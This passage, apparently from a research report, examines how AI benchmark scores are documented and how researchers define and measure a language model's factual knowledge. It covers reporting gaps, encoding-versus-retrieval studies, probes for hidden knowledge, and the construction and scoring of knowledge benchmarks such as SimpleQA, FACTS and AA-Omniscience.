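Not every benchmark belongs to a composite. The path shows which test a score refers to, but not how someone ran the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9% instead of 99.4%, a difference the path alone can't explain.

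The software then computes four signals:

- **Reproducibility** flags a result if it lacks the basic settings that someone would need to run the test again.
- **Reporting completeness** is the share of 28 descriptive fields that have been filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring rule and known limitations.
- **Provenance** identifies who reported the score and whether they developed the model. It also lists known risks of the benchmark.
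- **Comparability** flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5%, either between setups or between organizations.

Because the signals concern documentation, a benchmark can score well on completeness and still be a poor test, or fail to measure what its name suggests. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present high completeness as a sign of quality, which is partly why they give no grades.

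### What the study found

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For most tests, this figure counts only two settings, temperature (missing in 93.9% of cases) and maximum output length (missing in 95.6%). Tests in which a model works through a task in many steps also need a plan and limits for the run, and every record of such a test lacked both.

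A missing setting makes a score harder to check, but it doesn't make the score wrong. The tester may have used sensible settings without writing them down, or may have published them somewhere the collection doesn't cover. Even a record with both fields may not be enough to repeat a test, because it may lack the prompt, and the software doesn't check for the random seed or the hardware.

Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. The collection had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. The sample is small, but it compares the same models on the same tests.

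The median benchmark had 10.7% of its descriptive fields filled in. Completeness seems to depend mostly on whether the collection has a separate description of the benchmark, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore reflects how few benchmarks have descriptions more than how good those descriptions are.

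For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, usually an outsider such as a leaderboard. The share of results that came only from the developer was 15.1% for tests of multi-step tasks, 12.5% for general tests and 0.8% for safety tests. The problem is that nobody has repeated most results, whoever produced them. Repeated results are more common for popular tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a well-known exam-style test, 166 of 401 models had results from at least two organizations.

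When several organizations did test the same model, their scores often disagreed. The study found 181 groups of results that allowed scores from different organizations to be compared on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores diverged beyond the 5% threshold. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% showed a divergence on any metric, but many of these pairs apparently had no scores on a shared metric to compare. The 51.9% therefore applies to the 181 groups, not to benchmark scores in general.

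The threshold of 5 percentage points is also the same for every test, whatever its size. On GPQA Diamond, that is about the margin of error for a single score, so two careful testers could differ by that much by chance. On a test with 10,000 questions, a gap that large would almost certainly have another cause.

Some gaps between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but they may have tested different sizes of the model, which Meta released in versions from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. If so, the information in the first row of the table of required information would explain the whole discrepancy.

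The project's website keeps adding results, so its totals no longer match the paper's. On November 11, 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 78% lacked at least one item of setup information, and the rate of divergence between organizations was 21%. These figures don't show that reporting improved after June, because the collection had grown and the rules had changed. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the Coalition now asks developers for a longer list of details, including the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, the handling of long conversations and the number of attempts. Most of these would have helped a reader interpret the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

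### Proposals for better reporting

Several groups have proposed standard ways to supply the missing information. They document different things, so a developer could use them together.

| Proposal | What it documents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One model's results on many tests | A short summary published with the model |
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark's purpose, method and limitations | A description of the test |
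| Every Eval Ever | Individual test runs, with settings and scores | A shared format and database |
| Evaluation Cards | All of the above kinds of information, and what is missing | A website that combines existing sources |

EvalCards are the closest to a model card. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that the original model card format doesn't tell developers to link each result to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring rule. Their format gives each result a row that lists all three. It also has space for outsiders' risk assessments, and the proposal calls for a procedure for readers to challenge claims.

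The team filled in sample cards from what developers had published. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three tests under "Knowledge". The model scored 61.3 on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt, 23.2 on PopQA with 15 examples and 56.5 on TruthfulQA with six. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba, lists 11 capability results but no scoring rule for six. A standard form makes such gaps easy to see, though it can't fill them if the developer never published the information.

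BenchmarkCards describe the test itself, so the developer of each new model doesn't have to explain it again. Writing them by hand takes a lot of work. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, had a language model draft them from the benchmark's research paper and online files. Their software then splits the draft into single statements and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how well the sources support it. A person or a model corrects the low-scoring statements. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't catch omissions. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass.

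Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is the main source of results for Evaluation Cards. It can store both the total score from a run and the model's results on individual questions. Because it has converters for common testing software, testers don't have to copy their settings into a form. That matters because few developers have taken up earlier checklists, as Reuel and colleagues note.

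The US government is also working on guidance. Reuel and colleagues cite NIST AI 800-2, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as an initial public draft from January 2026. The title they give, on managing misuse risk, appears to belong to a different NIST document, AI 800-1, so it is safer to look up the draft by its number.

If everyone adopted these proposals, readers could put much more trust in a score such as OLMo 2's 23.2 on PopQA, a test of short factual questions. They would know the exact versions of the model and the test, the 15 examples in the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the margin of error. An outside tester would have repeated the run and got nearly the same result. Readers could then be confident that the model answers a little under a quarter of the questions correctly under those conditions,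 but they couldn't tell from the score which facts the model knows. They could identify some of them from a published log of the individual answers, though only among the facts PopQA covers.

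## What it means for a language model to know a fact

Anyone who wants to list the facts a model knows needs a rule for what goes on the list. Researchers have used several, and a fact can pass under one and fail under another. Here is how five of them apply to the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club:

| Rule | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Completion | Finish "Oasis played its first gig at the" with "Boardwalk" once |
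| Rephrasing | Name the Boardwalk however the user words the question |
| Both directions | Also answer "Oasis" to a question about which band first played at the Boardwalk |
| Recognition | Pick the Boardwalk from a list of clubs, or accept it as correct |
| Internal states | Nothing: researchers look for a difference between right and wrong clubs in the model's internal calculations |

Petroni and colleagues used the completion rule in 2019, in the paper that first compared language models with knowledge bases. The rule is easy to apply, but the result can depend on the prompt. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but names Hamburg when the sentence starts "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". The completion rule would count this model as knowing the capital because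 of its first answer, while the rephrasing rule would not. The rephrasing rule leaves open how many wordings are enough, and recent studies have used anything from two to twenty.

The rule that a model must recall a fact in both directions detects a different failure. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first show but not which band played its first show at the Boardwalk, which researchers call the reversal curse. However, many facts have no usable reverse question. "Who was born in Shanghai?" has millions of right answers, so a model that doesn't name a particular person may still know where that person was born.

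### Does a correct answer amount to knowledge?

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge so they could apply to language models, then asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, what they thought of each.

| Definition | What it would mean for a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
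| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a traceable reason for that | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model arrived at it only by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | The claim helps the model get other relevant matters right | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

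The two definitions that both groups liked most are very hard to test, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Most studies of language models use something closer to true belief and don't check what follows from the claim.

A model's answers to related questions can change whether it counts as knowing a fact. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Together, those last two answers imply that a platypus isn't a mammal, so the model fails the strict version of true belief. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model described egg-laying mammals correctly, which would satisfy the definition of knowledge that requires a justification.

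Of those surveyed, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought that current language models know anything. The team recruited participants through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion in either field. Someone compiling an inventory of what a model knows only has to decide which behavior should put a statement on the list.

### Consistency as a matter of degree

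A model that names the Boardwalk nine times out of ten is in a different position from one that alternates between two clubs. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, offer a way to classify such cases. They write 20 versions of a question, collect 100 answers from the model, and use statistical tests to find out which answers stand out from the rest. Each question then gets one of five statuses. If the Oasis question offered three clubs, 100 answers could divide like this:

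| Status | Boardwalk | Club B | Club C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Conflicting correct | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Absent | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Conflicting wrong | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Consistent wrong | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but the tests would classify them this way. In the "absent" row, the Boardwalk's small lead could easily be chance. The first two rows show why Xiao and colleagues didn't use entropy, a common measure of uncertainty. Entropy is about 1.37 for both, although one club has a clear lead in one row and two clubs share the lead in the other.

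The team applied KScope to nine open models, using two sets of medical questions and two of general ones. The models were consistent, whether right or wrong, more often than they were conflicted, and when they were conflicted, the right answer was usually among the answers they favored. Larger models had "consistent correct" knowledge more often than smaller ones in the same family. But all the questions were multiple choice, so the results only show whether a model can recognize the right answer. A model with "consistent correct" knowledge of the Boardwalk might not name the club if it weren't listed as an option.

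### Empty shelves and lost keys

If a model can't say which band first played at the Boardwalk, its weights may not contain the fact, or they may contain it in a form that this question doesn't bring out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key, and introduces a test to tell them apart without looking inside the model.

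The test has the model answer each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague answers and refusals don't count. With five correct answers, one incorrect and two refusals, the grade is 5/6, or 0.83. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5.

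Calderon and colleagues then define three terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the text in which it probably met the fact during training.
- It *knows* a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction, with different wordings.
- It *retrieves* a fact if it both encodes and knows it. (The paper's word is "recall", which also has a separate meaning in scoring.)

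They ran the ordinary questions with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work toward an answer before giving it. Some models think by default, and the others were told to reason step by step. The models always did the encoding tasks without thinking, because they could otherwise work out facts they hadn't stored.

The facts come from WikiProfile, a benchmark that the team built from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out facts that looked hard to guess, wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard ambiguous ones. A manual check left 2,150 facts. Each has ten tasks: the two encoding tasks, the four ordinary questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. A direct question asks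 for the bassist, and a reverse question asks for the band.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI produced more than 4 million graded answers. The table gives the results for five of them, in percent of facts:

| Model | Retrieves without thinking | Retrieves only with thinking | Encodes but can't retrieve | Doesn't encode or know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 22 | 12 | 4 |
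| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 | 32 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 7 | 33 | 35 |

The rows leave out a small group of facts, about 1% or less, that a model knew with thinking but didn't appear to encode.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 still failed to retrieve 34% of all the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Most of these models' errors were therefore failures to retrieve facts they had encoded. Among the small Gemma models, the larger ones did better mainly because they encoded more facts. The share of facts that Gemma 3 didn't encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it encoded but couldn't retrieve rose from 13% to 32%.

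Retrieval failed most often on obscure subjects. GPT-5 encoded 98% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 91% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could retrieve 78% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 53% in the obscure group. Earlier studies, including the one by Smith and colleagues on scholarly references, found that models do worse on obscure topics. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that many of the facts large models fail to produce may be in their weights, at least for subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

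The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. But as described, those tests compare overall success rates, so they would not detect inconsistency in a model that got some facts right only in the first wording and an equal number only in the second.

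### What thinking recovers

In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't retrieve directly. It recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they didn't encode, according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a later summary of the study. The difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. Thinking helped most where direct retrieval was weakest. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between popular and obscure facts from 25 percentage points to 15, and the gap between directions from 9 to 2.

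Elhelo and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They identified small groups of parameters that a model relied on for one fact in one kind of task, such as open questions, and switched them off. In one set of tests, this reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parameters for a different kind of task harmed the answers with reasoning more. A model that reasons seems able to reach the same fact by several routes.

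Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong final answer is more likely when the model makes up facts along the way. Models don't necessarily think well about factual questions by default, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that training can make them better at it. More training may therefore let a model retrieve a fact it can't retrieve today, even if the developer adds no new facts.

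### What the encoding test could get wrong

The claim that large models encode nearly everything in WikiProfile depends on two tasks. In the completion task, the model receives the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, about 100 words on average, and continues it. The text for the band Love and Money gives its name, city, year of formation and other members, and stops just before the bassist's name. The second task gives nearly the same text but ends with a question, because chatbots don't always continue a passage in the expected way.

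A model could pass without having stored the fact. The paragraph contains far more clues than an ordinary question, and a capable model may use them to narrow the possibilities to one. The team tried to exclude guessable facts, but a language model made most of those decisions. Testing a model on the same tasks with facts from after its training cutoff would show how often the clues alone are enough.

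A model could also fail the test even though it had stored the fact, for instance because it learned the fact from a newspaper article with a different structure. The test would then undercount the facts the model has stored. This may explain some of the facts that models knew with thinking but didn't appear to encode.

The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tasks but all four ordinary questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task and the results were independent, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though it is no worse at questions than at completions. Real results aren't independent, since a model that passes one wording usually passes the other. GPT-5 also failed the direct questions for 17% of the facts it encoded, so some gap remains without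 the reverse questions. But the headline figures of 26% and 34% probably exaggerate how many encoded facts models can't recall.

Using a language model as the judge is less of a worry. On a sample of 4,160 answers, judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade 98.2% of the time. The main conclusions also held when the team changed the pass mark of 0.5.

More important for an inventory, the 95% to 98% applies only to these 2,150 facts. The team took them from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 has encoded 95% of the facts in a local newspaper's archive.

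### Recognizing a fact and producing it

Calderon and colleagues also attribute the reversal curse to a failure to recall facts the model has stored, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. GPT-5 chose the right answer to 91% of the reverse questions and 86% of the direct ones. But the wrong options may have been easier to rule out in the reverse questions. In the paper's example, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again". The direct version is harder because its wrong options include another member of the band, Love and Money.

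In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) had more control over what their models had seen. They made up 150 facts, such as a cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight small and medium-sized open models on ten sentences about each fact. The models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

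The team then rewrote the training sentences to give each question a new answer. The models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. An inventory based on recognition would therefore list both, as if the disease had two cures. Large commercial models showed a weaker form of this problem with pop charts. They were worse at rejecting a song for a given chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

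Recognition can still be useful. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about both scores, it will accept only the right one in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither.

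More reasoning effort made little difference to whether these models produced the right answer. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' findings, but they compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort. A model also has little to reason from when asked for a basketball score.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that recognizing a fact is a weaker form of producing it, and that a model that can produce an answer can therefore always recognize it. For the facts it had encoded, GPT-4.1 passed the direct questions slightly more often in open form (86%) than in multiple-choice form (85%). Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 simple facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, testing each in six formats, including completion, open questions and true-or-false statements. They checked whether the model, when it could use a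 fact in one format, could also use it in others it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it couldn't do so by the expected point in training.

Facts that the model could produce carried over to other formats more often than facts it could only recognize. Excluding transfer to true-or-false statements, the rates were 40% to 90% for the first group and 3% to 42% for the second. A correct open-ended answer is therefore better evidence of broadly usable knowledge than a correct multiple-choice answer. The facts tested were well known, such as capitals and official languages, so these rates may not apply to obscure facts.

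### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that show up in a model's internal calculations but not in its answers. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

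The score can come from outside or inside the model. The outside scores use the probabilities the model gives to words, either when it generates the answer or when it judges whether the answer is true. The inside score comes from a probe, a simple classifier the team trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. If the probe gives a higher K than any outside score, the model has what the team calls hidden knowledge.

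One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

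Across about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best outside score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that a wrong answer doesn't prove the fact is missing from the weights. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the fact in any everyday sense, because someone else had to supply the right answer before the probe could pick it out. All 1,000 attempts used the same wording, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt might bring out some facts that seem to exist only in a model's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues studied only small models because the method needs so much computation, so it isn't clear how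 large the gap is in the biggest models.

### Four hard cases

A lucky guess can easily pass the completion rule. Asking again helps if the model guesses at random, because with four options it would have only about a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight answers right. But models often guess systematically. A model that answers "Italy" whenever it sees an Italian surname will give the same birthplace every time, and will often be right. One way to detect this is to remove the name from the question. If the answer stays the same, it is probably a guess. Fierro and colleagues describe a study that excluded facts on similar grounds.

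A different problem is that models can infer facts they haven't stored. A model that has stored a composer's birthplace as Vienna can work out that the composer was born in Austria, and perhaps that the birthplace is on the Danube. If every such conclusion counts as an entry, the length of the inventory depends on how many conclusions someone thinks to ask for. Marking inferred statements separately makes more sense, though outsiders often can't tell whether a model remembered a fact or inferred it. Calderon and colleagues turn off the model's thinking, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

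Models also make some false statements consistently, such as that BMW makes the Volvo B58. Under most of the philosophers' definitions these can't be knowledge, because they aren't true, but KScope calls them "consistent wrong knowledge". An inventory should include them, because users will run into them and leaving them out would make the model look more reliable than it is. It should record whether each statement is true in a separate column.

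A refusal is the hardest case to interpret. KScope classifies a fact as absent if the model refuses, or gives some other invalid answer, significantly more than half the time (at least 59 times in 100). Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of the grade, and test designers disagree about how to score them. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, refused most open questions about obscure events but didn't hold back in the same way when it had to judge an answer. A safeguard may also cause a refusal, for example on a question about a virus. An inventory should therefore record a refusal as "no answer" instead of "doesn't know".

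### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule can change the size of an inventory by half. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 holds 62% of the facts if it has to pass all four questions without thinking, 84% if it may think, and 95% if encoding is enough. A suitable rule depends on what the reader wants to do with the list:

| Purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Describing what users will hear from a model | The model repeatedly produces the statement, true or false, in answer to ordinary questions |
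| Relying on a model without search | The answer is correct in several wordings, and in both directions where the reverse question has one answer |
| Using a model to check other people's claims | The model accepts true statements and rejects similar false ones |
| Deciding how to improve a model | Separate tests of encoding and retrieval, since an empty shelf may need more training data and a lost key may not |
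| Checking that a model no longer holds private or dangerous information | Every available test, including thinking and internal states |

The last purpose requires the widest search because a model that fails an open question may still use the fact in another format. Elhelo and colleagues warn that methods for removing a fact may work for one kind of question but leave the fact accessible through others.

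For a public inventory, the most practical rule is to count a statement as known if the model produces it repeatedly. This rule works on closed models and, unlike multiple-choice questions and probes, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. It will miss facts that open prompts don't bring out, so a missing statement is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Each entry should include the prompt, how many times the model gave the statement, and whether thinking was on.

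## How tests of factual knowledge are built and scored

Most tests of factual knowledge apply something close to the completion rule, giving the model one attempt at each question and no access to search. The tests differ in where the questions come from, which answers count as correct and what happens when a model declines to answer. These choices affect a model's score and sometimes its rank.

### MMLU

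MMLU, which dates from 2020, is probably the best-known knowledge test for language models. Its exam-style questions cover 57 subjects, including law and astronomy, and each question has four options. Multiple choice is popular because software can easily read a model's choice and compare it with the answer key, as *ComparisonQA* (2024) points out.

The drawback is that guessing pays. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random for the rest, its expected score is

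k + (1 − k) / 4

OLMo 2 7B, the small open model with the sample EvalCard, scored 61.3% on MMLU. A model that knew 48% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. OLMo could know even fewer, because a model that can rule out one or two options guesses better than chance.

MMLU is now mainly of historical interest because it is saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. If two models score 96% and 97% on a 1,000-question test, the gap could be chance, because the margin of error is about one point. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a model with perfect knowledge would score only 97%. A saturated test still separates weak models from strong ones, but it can't rank the strong ones or show how much they know beyond its questions.

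A harder version, MMLU-Pro, has 12,000 questions with ten options each, which cuts the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to 10%. It didn't stay useful for long either. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its overall index of model ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

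### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when older question sets had become too easy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, on which leading models of the time scored below 50%. One is about the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Models answer without a list of options, and an LLM judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

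People wrote the questions, and some of them seem to have found a formula and stuck to it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Dates made up a third of all answers, and some of the reference answers were wrong. The team, from Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked how Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed along the way:

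| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
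| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

F1 combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. It works out as

F1 = 100 × 2c / (n + t)

where c is the number of correct answers, n the number of questions and t the number attempted.

The first and last scores are almost the same only because fixing the answers raised the score by more than four points and removing easy questions lowered it by nearly three. The largest cut after the first step removed 809 questions because of site restrictions on AI companies' use of content, not because of the questions' quality. As a result, the test lost facts that appear mainly on those sites.

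The score of 55.6 was the best in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5. Newer models would presumably do better.

### FACTS Parametric

Google's FACTS suite, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) present in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has four parts. FACTS Parametric is the one that tests recall without search. Its 2,104 questions include the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract and the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical. Each step in choosing them kept certain kinds of fact out:

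| Selection step | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| Start with questions that reflect wide user interest, then favor the less common topics | Facts that few people ask about |
| Keep questions with one short, stable answer | Explanations, and facts that change, such as today's fuel price |
| Have Gemini 2.5 Pro answer with search, and keep answers that a Wikipedia page supports | Facts recorded only in newspapers, archives or specialist databases |
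| Have five open-weight models answer without search, and keep questions that all five get wrong | Most well-known facts |
| Have three people check each question and answer | Disputed facts |

The fourth step probably affects the score most. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, and the filter removes 900 because at least one of the five models can answer each of them. A stronger model might get 99% of those 900 and 70% of the remaining 100. It would score 96% on all the candidates but 70% on the finished test. Any of the five filter models would score close to zero on the finished test, however much it knew. Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models for this step so that the filter wouldn't disadvantage the commercial models they planned to rank.

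The Wikipedia requirement probably has the opposite effect, since developers are likely to train on Wikipedia. Nobody knows how far the two effects offset each other, so a score on this test can't be converted into the share of all facts that a model knows, or even the share of facts in Wikipedia. This is an example of availability bias, the distortion that results when a test covers only what its designers thought to ask.

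In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 63.2%. GPT-5 scored 55.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which could favor Google's models. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a mixed panel that included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. That check doesn't cover the third selection step, which discarded questions if Gemini couldn't find an answer supported by Wikipedia.

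### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built a test of professional knowledge, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Software drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. The team also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, so this test also leaves out easy facts.

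The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then gives one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

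The leading score has risen quickly:

| Date | Version | Leading model | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| Fall 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Early December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

The two middle rows come from earlier editions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, one from the months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's release and the other from *AA-Omniscience*. The last row comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become saturated. This version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

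Removing easy questions lowers scores even though the models haven't changed. If a model gets 670 of 1,000 questions right and the tester removes 200 that every model can answer, its accuracy drops from 67% to 59%. The rise from 44 to 67 therefore probably understates the progress made that fall. However, the leaderboard labels the Fable entry "Default Fallback", so its score may include answers from the models that take over when Fable's safeguards block a question.

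### ElephantBench

The tests above accept one answer to each question. In August 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues introduced ElephantBench in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. It tests models on facts about which sources disagree. For instance, IMDb gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and a website of quotations gives August 27. A model has to give both dates to get full credit.

The team began with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, because those pages contain many rarely mentioned facts. A language model compared pages on the same subject and flagged contradictions. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 4,127 of the contradictions into 8,254 draft questions. The team kept a question only if authoritative public sources supported its answer and human reviewers approved it, which left 1,094.

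An LLM judge scores a response as complete recall if it contains every reference answer and nothing wrong. A response with only some of the reference answers and nothing wrong counts as partial recall, and one with none of them or with any wrong answer counts as failure. Of the 32 models tested, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did best, with 52.4% complete recall, 45.3% partial recall and 2.4% failure. The study predates GPT-6 and the latest Claude models.

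A failure rate of 2.4% is surprisingly low for a test of obscure facts. The requirement for authoritative sources may have excluded the most obscure ones, and Mother Teresa, one of the subjects, is well known. Complete recall varied by field, averaging 38.7% across the models for people, organizations and events but 6.2% for consumer products and services.

Partial recall is harder to interpret than failure because a model may know both dates and give only the one it treats as correct, which many users would prefer. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 percentage points, so the model had been leaving out many second answers it could produce. In two other cases that Pan and colleagues describe, reasoning led a model to treat one version as the consensus and drop the other. The 45.3% therefore can't be read as the share of questions for which Kimi K3 lacks the second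 answer.

### When a wrong answer costs a point

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Here are three invented models on a test with 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy | **60%** | 55% | 45% |
| F1 | 60 | **61** | 60 |
| Net score | 20 | 30 | **40** |

Model A wins on accuracy, B on F1 and C on net score. Accuracy encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than silence. If a wrong answer costs w points, a model that has a probability p of being right gains from answering only if

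p − w(1 − p) > 0, which means p > w / (1 + w)

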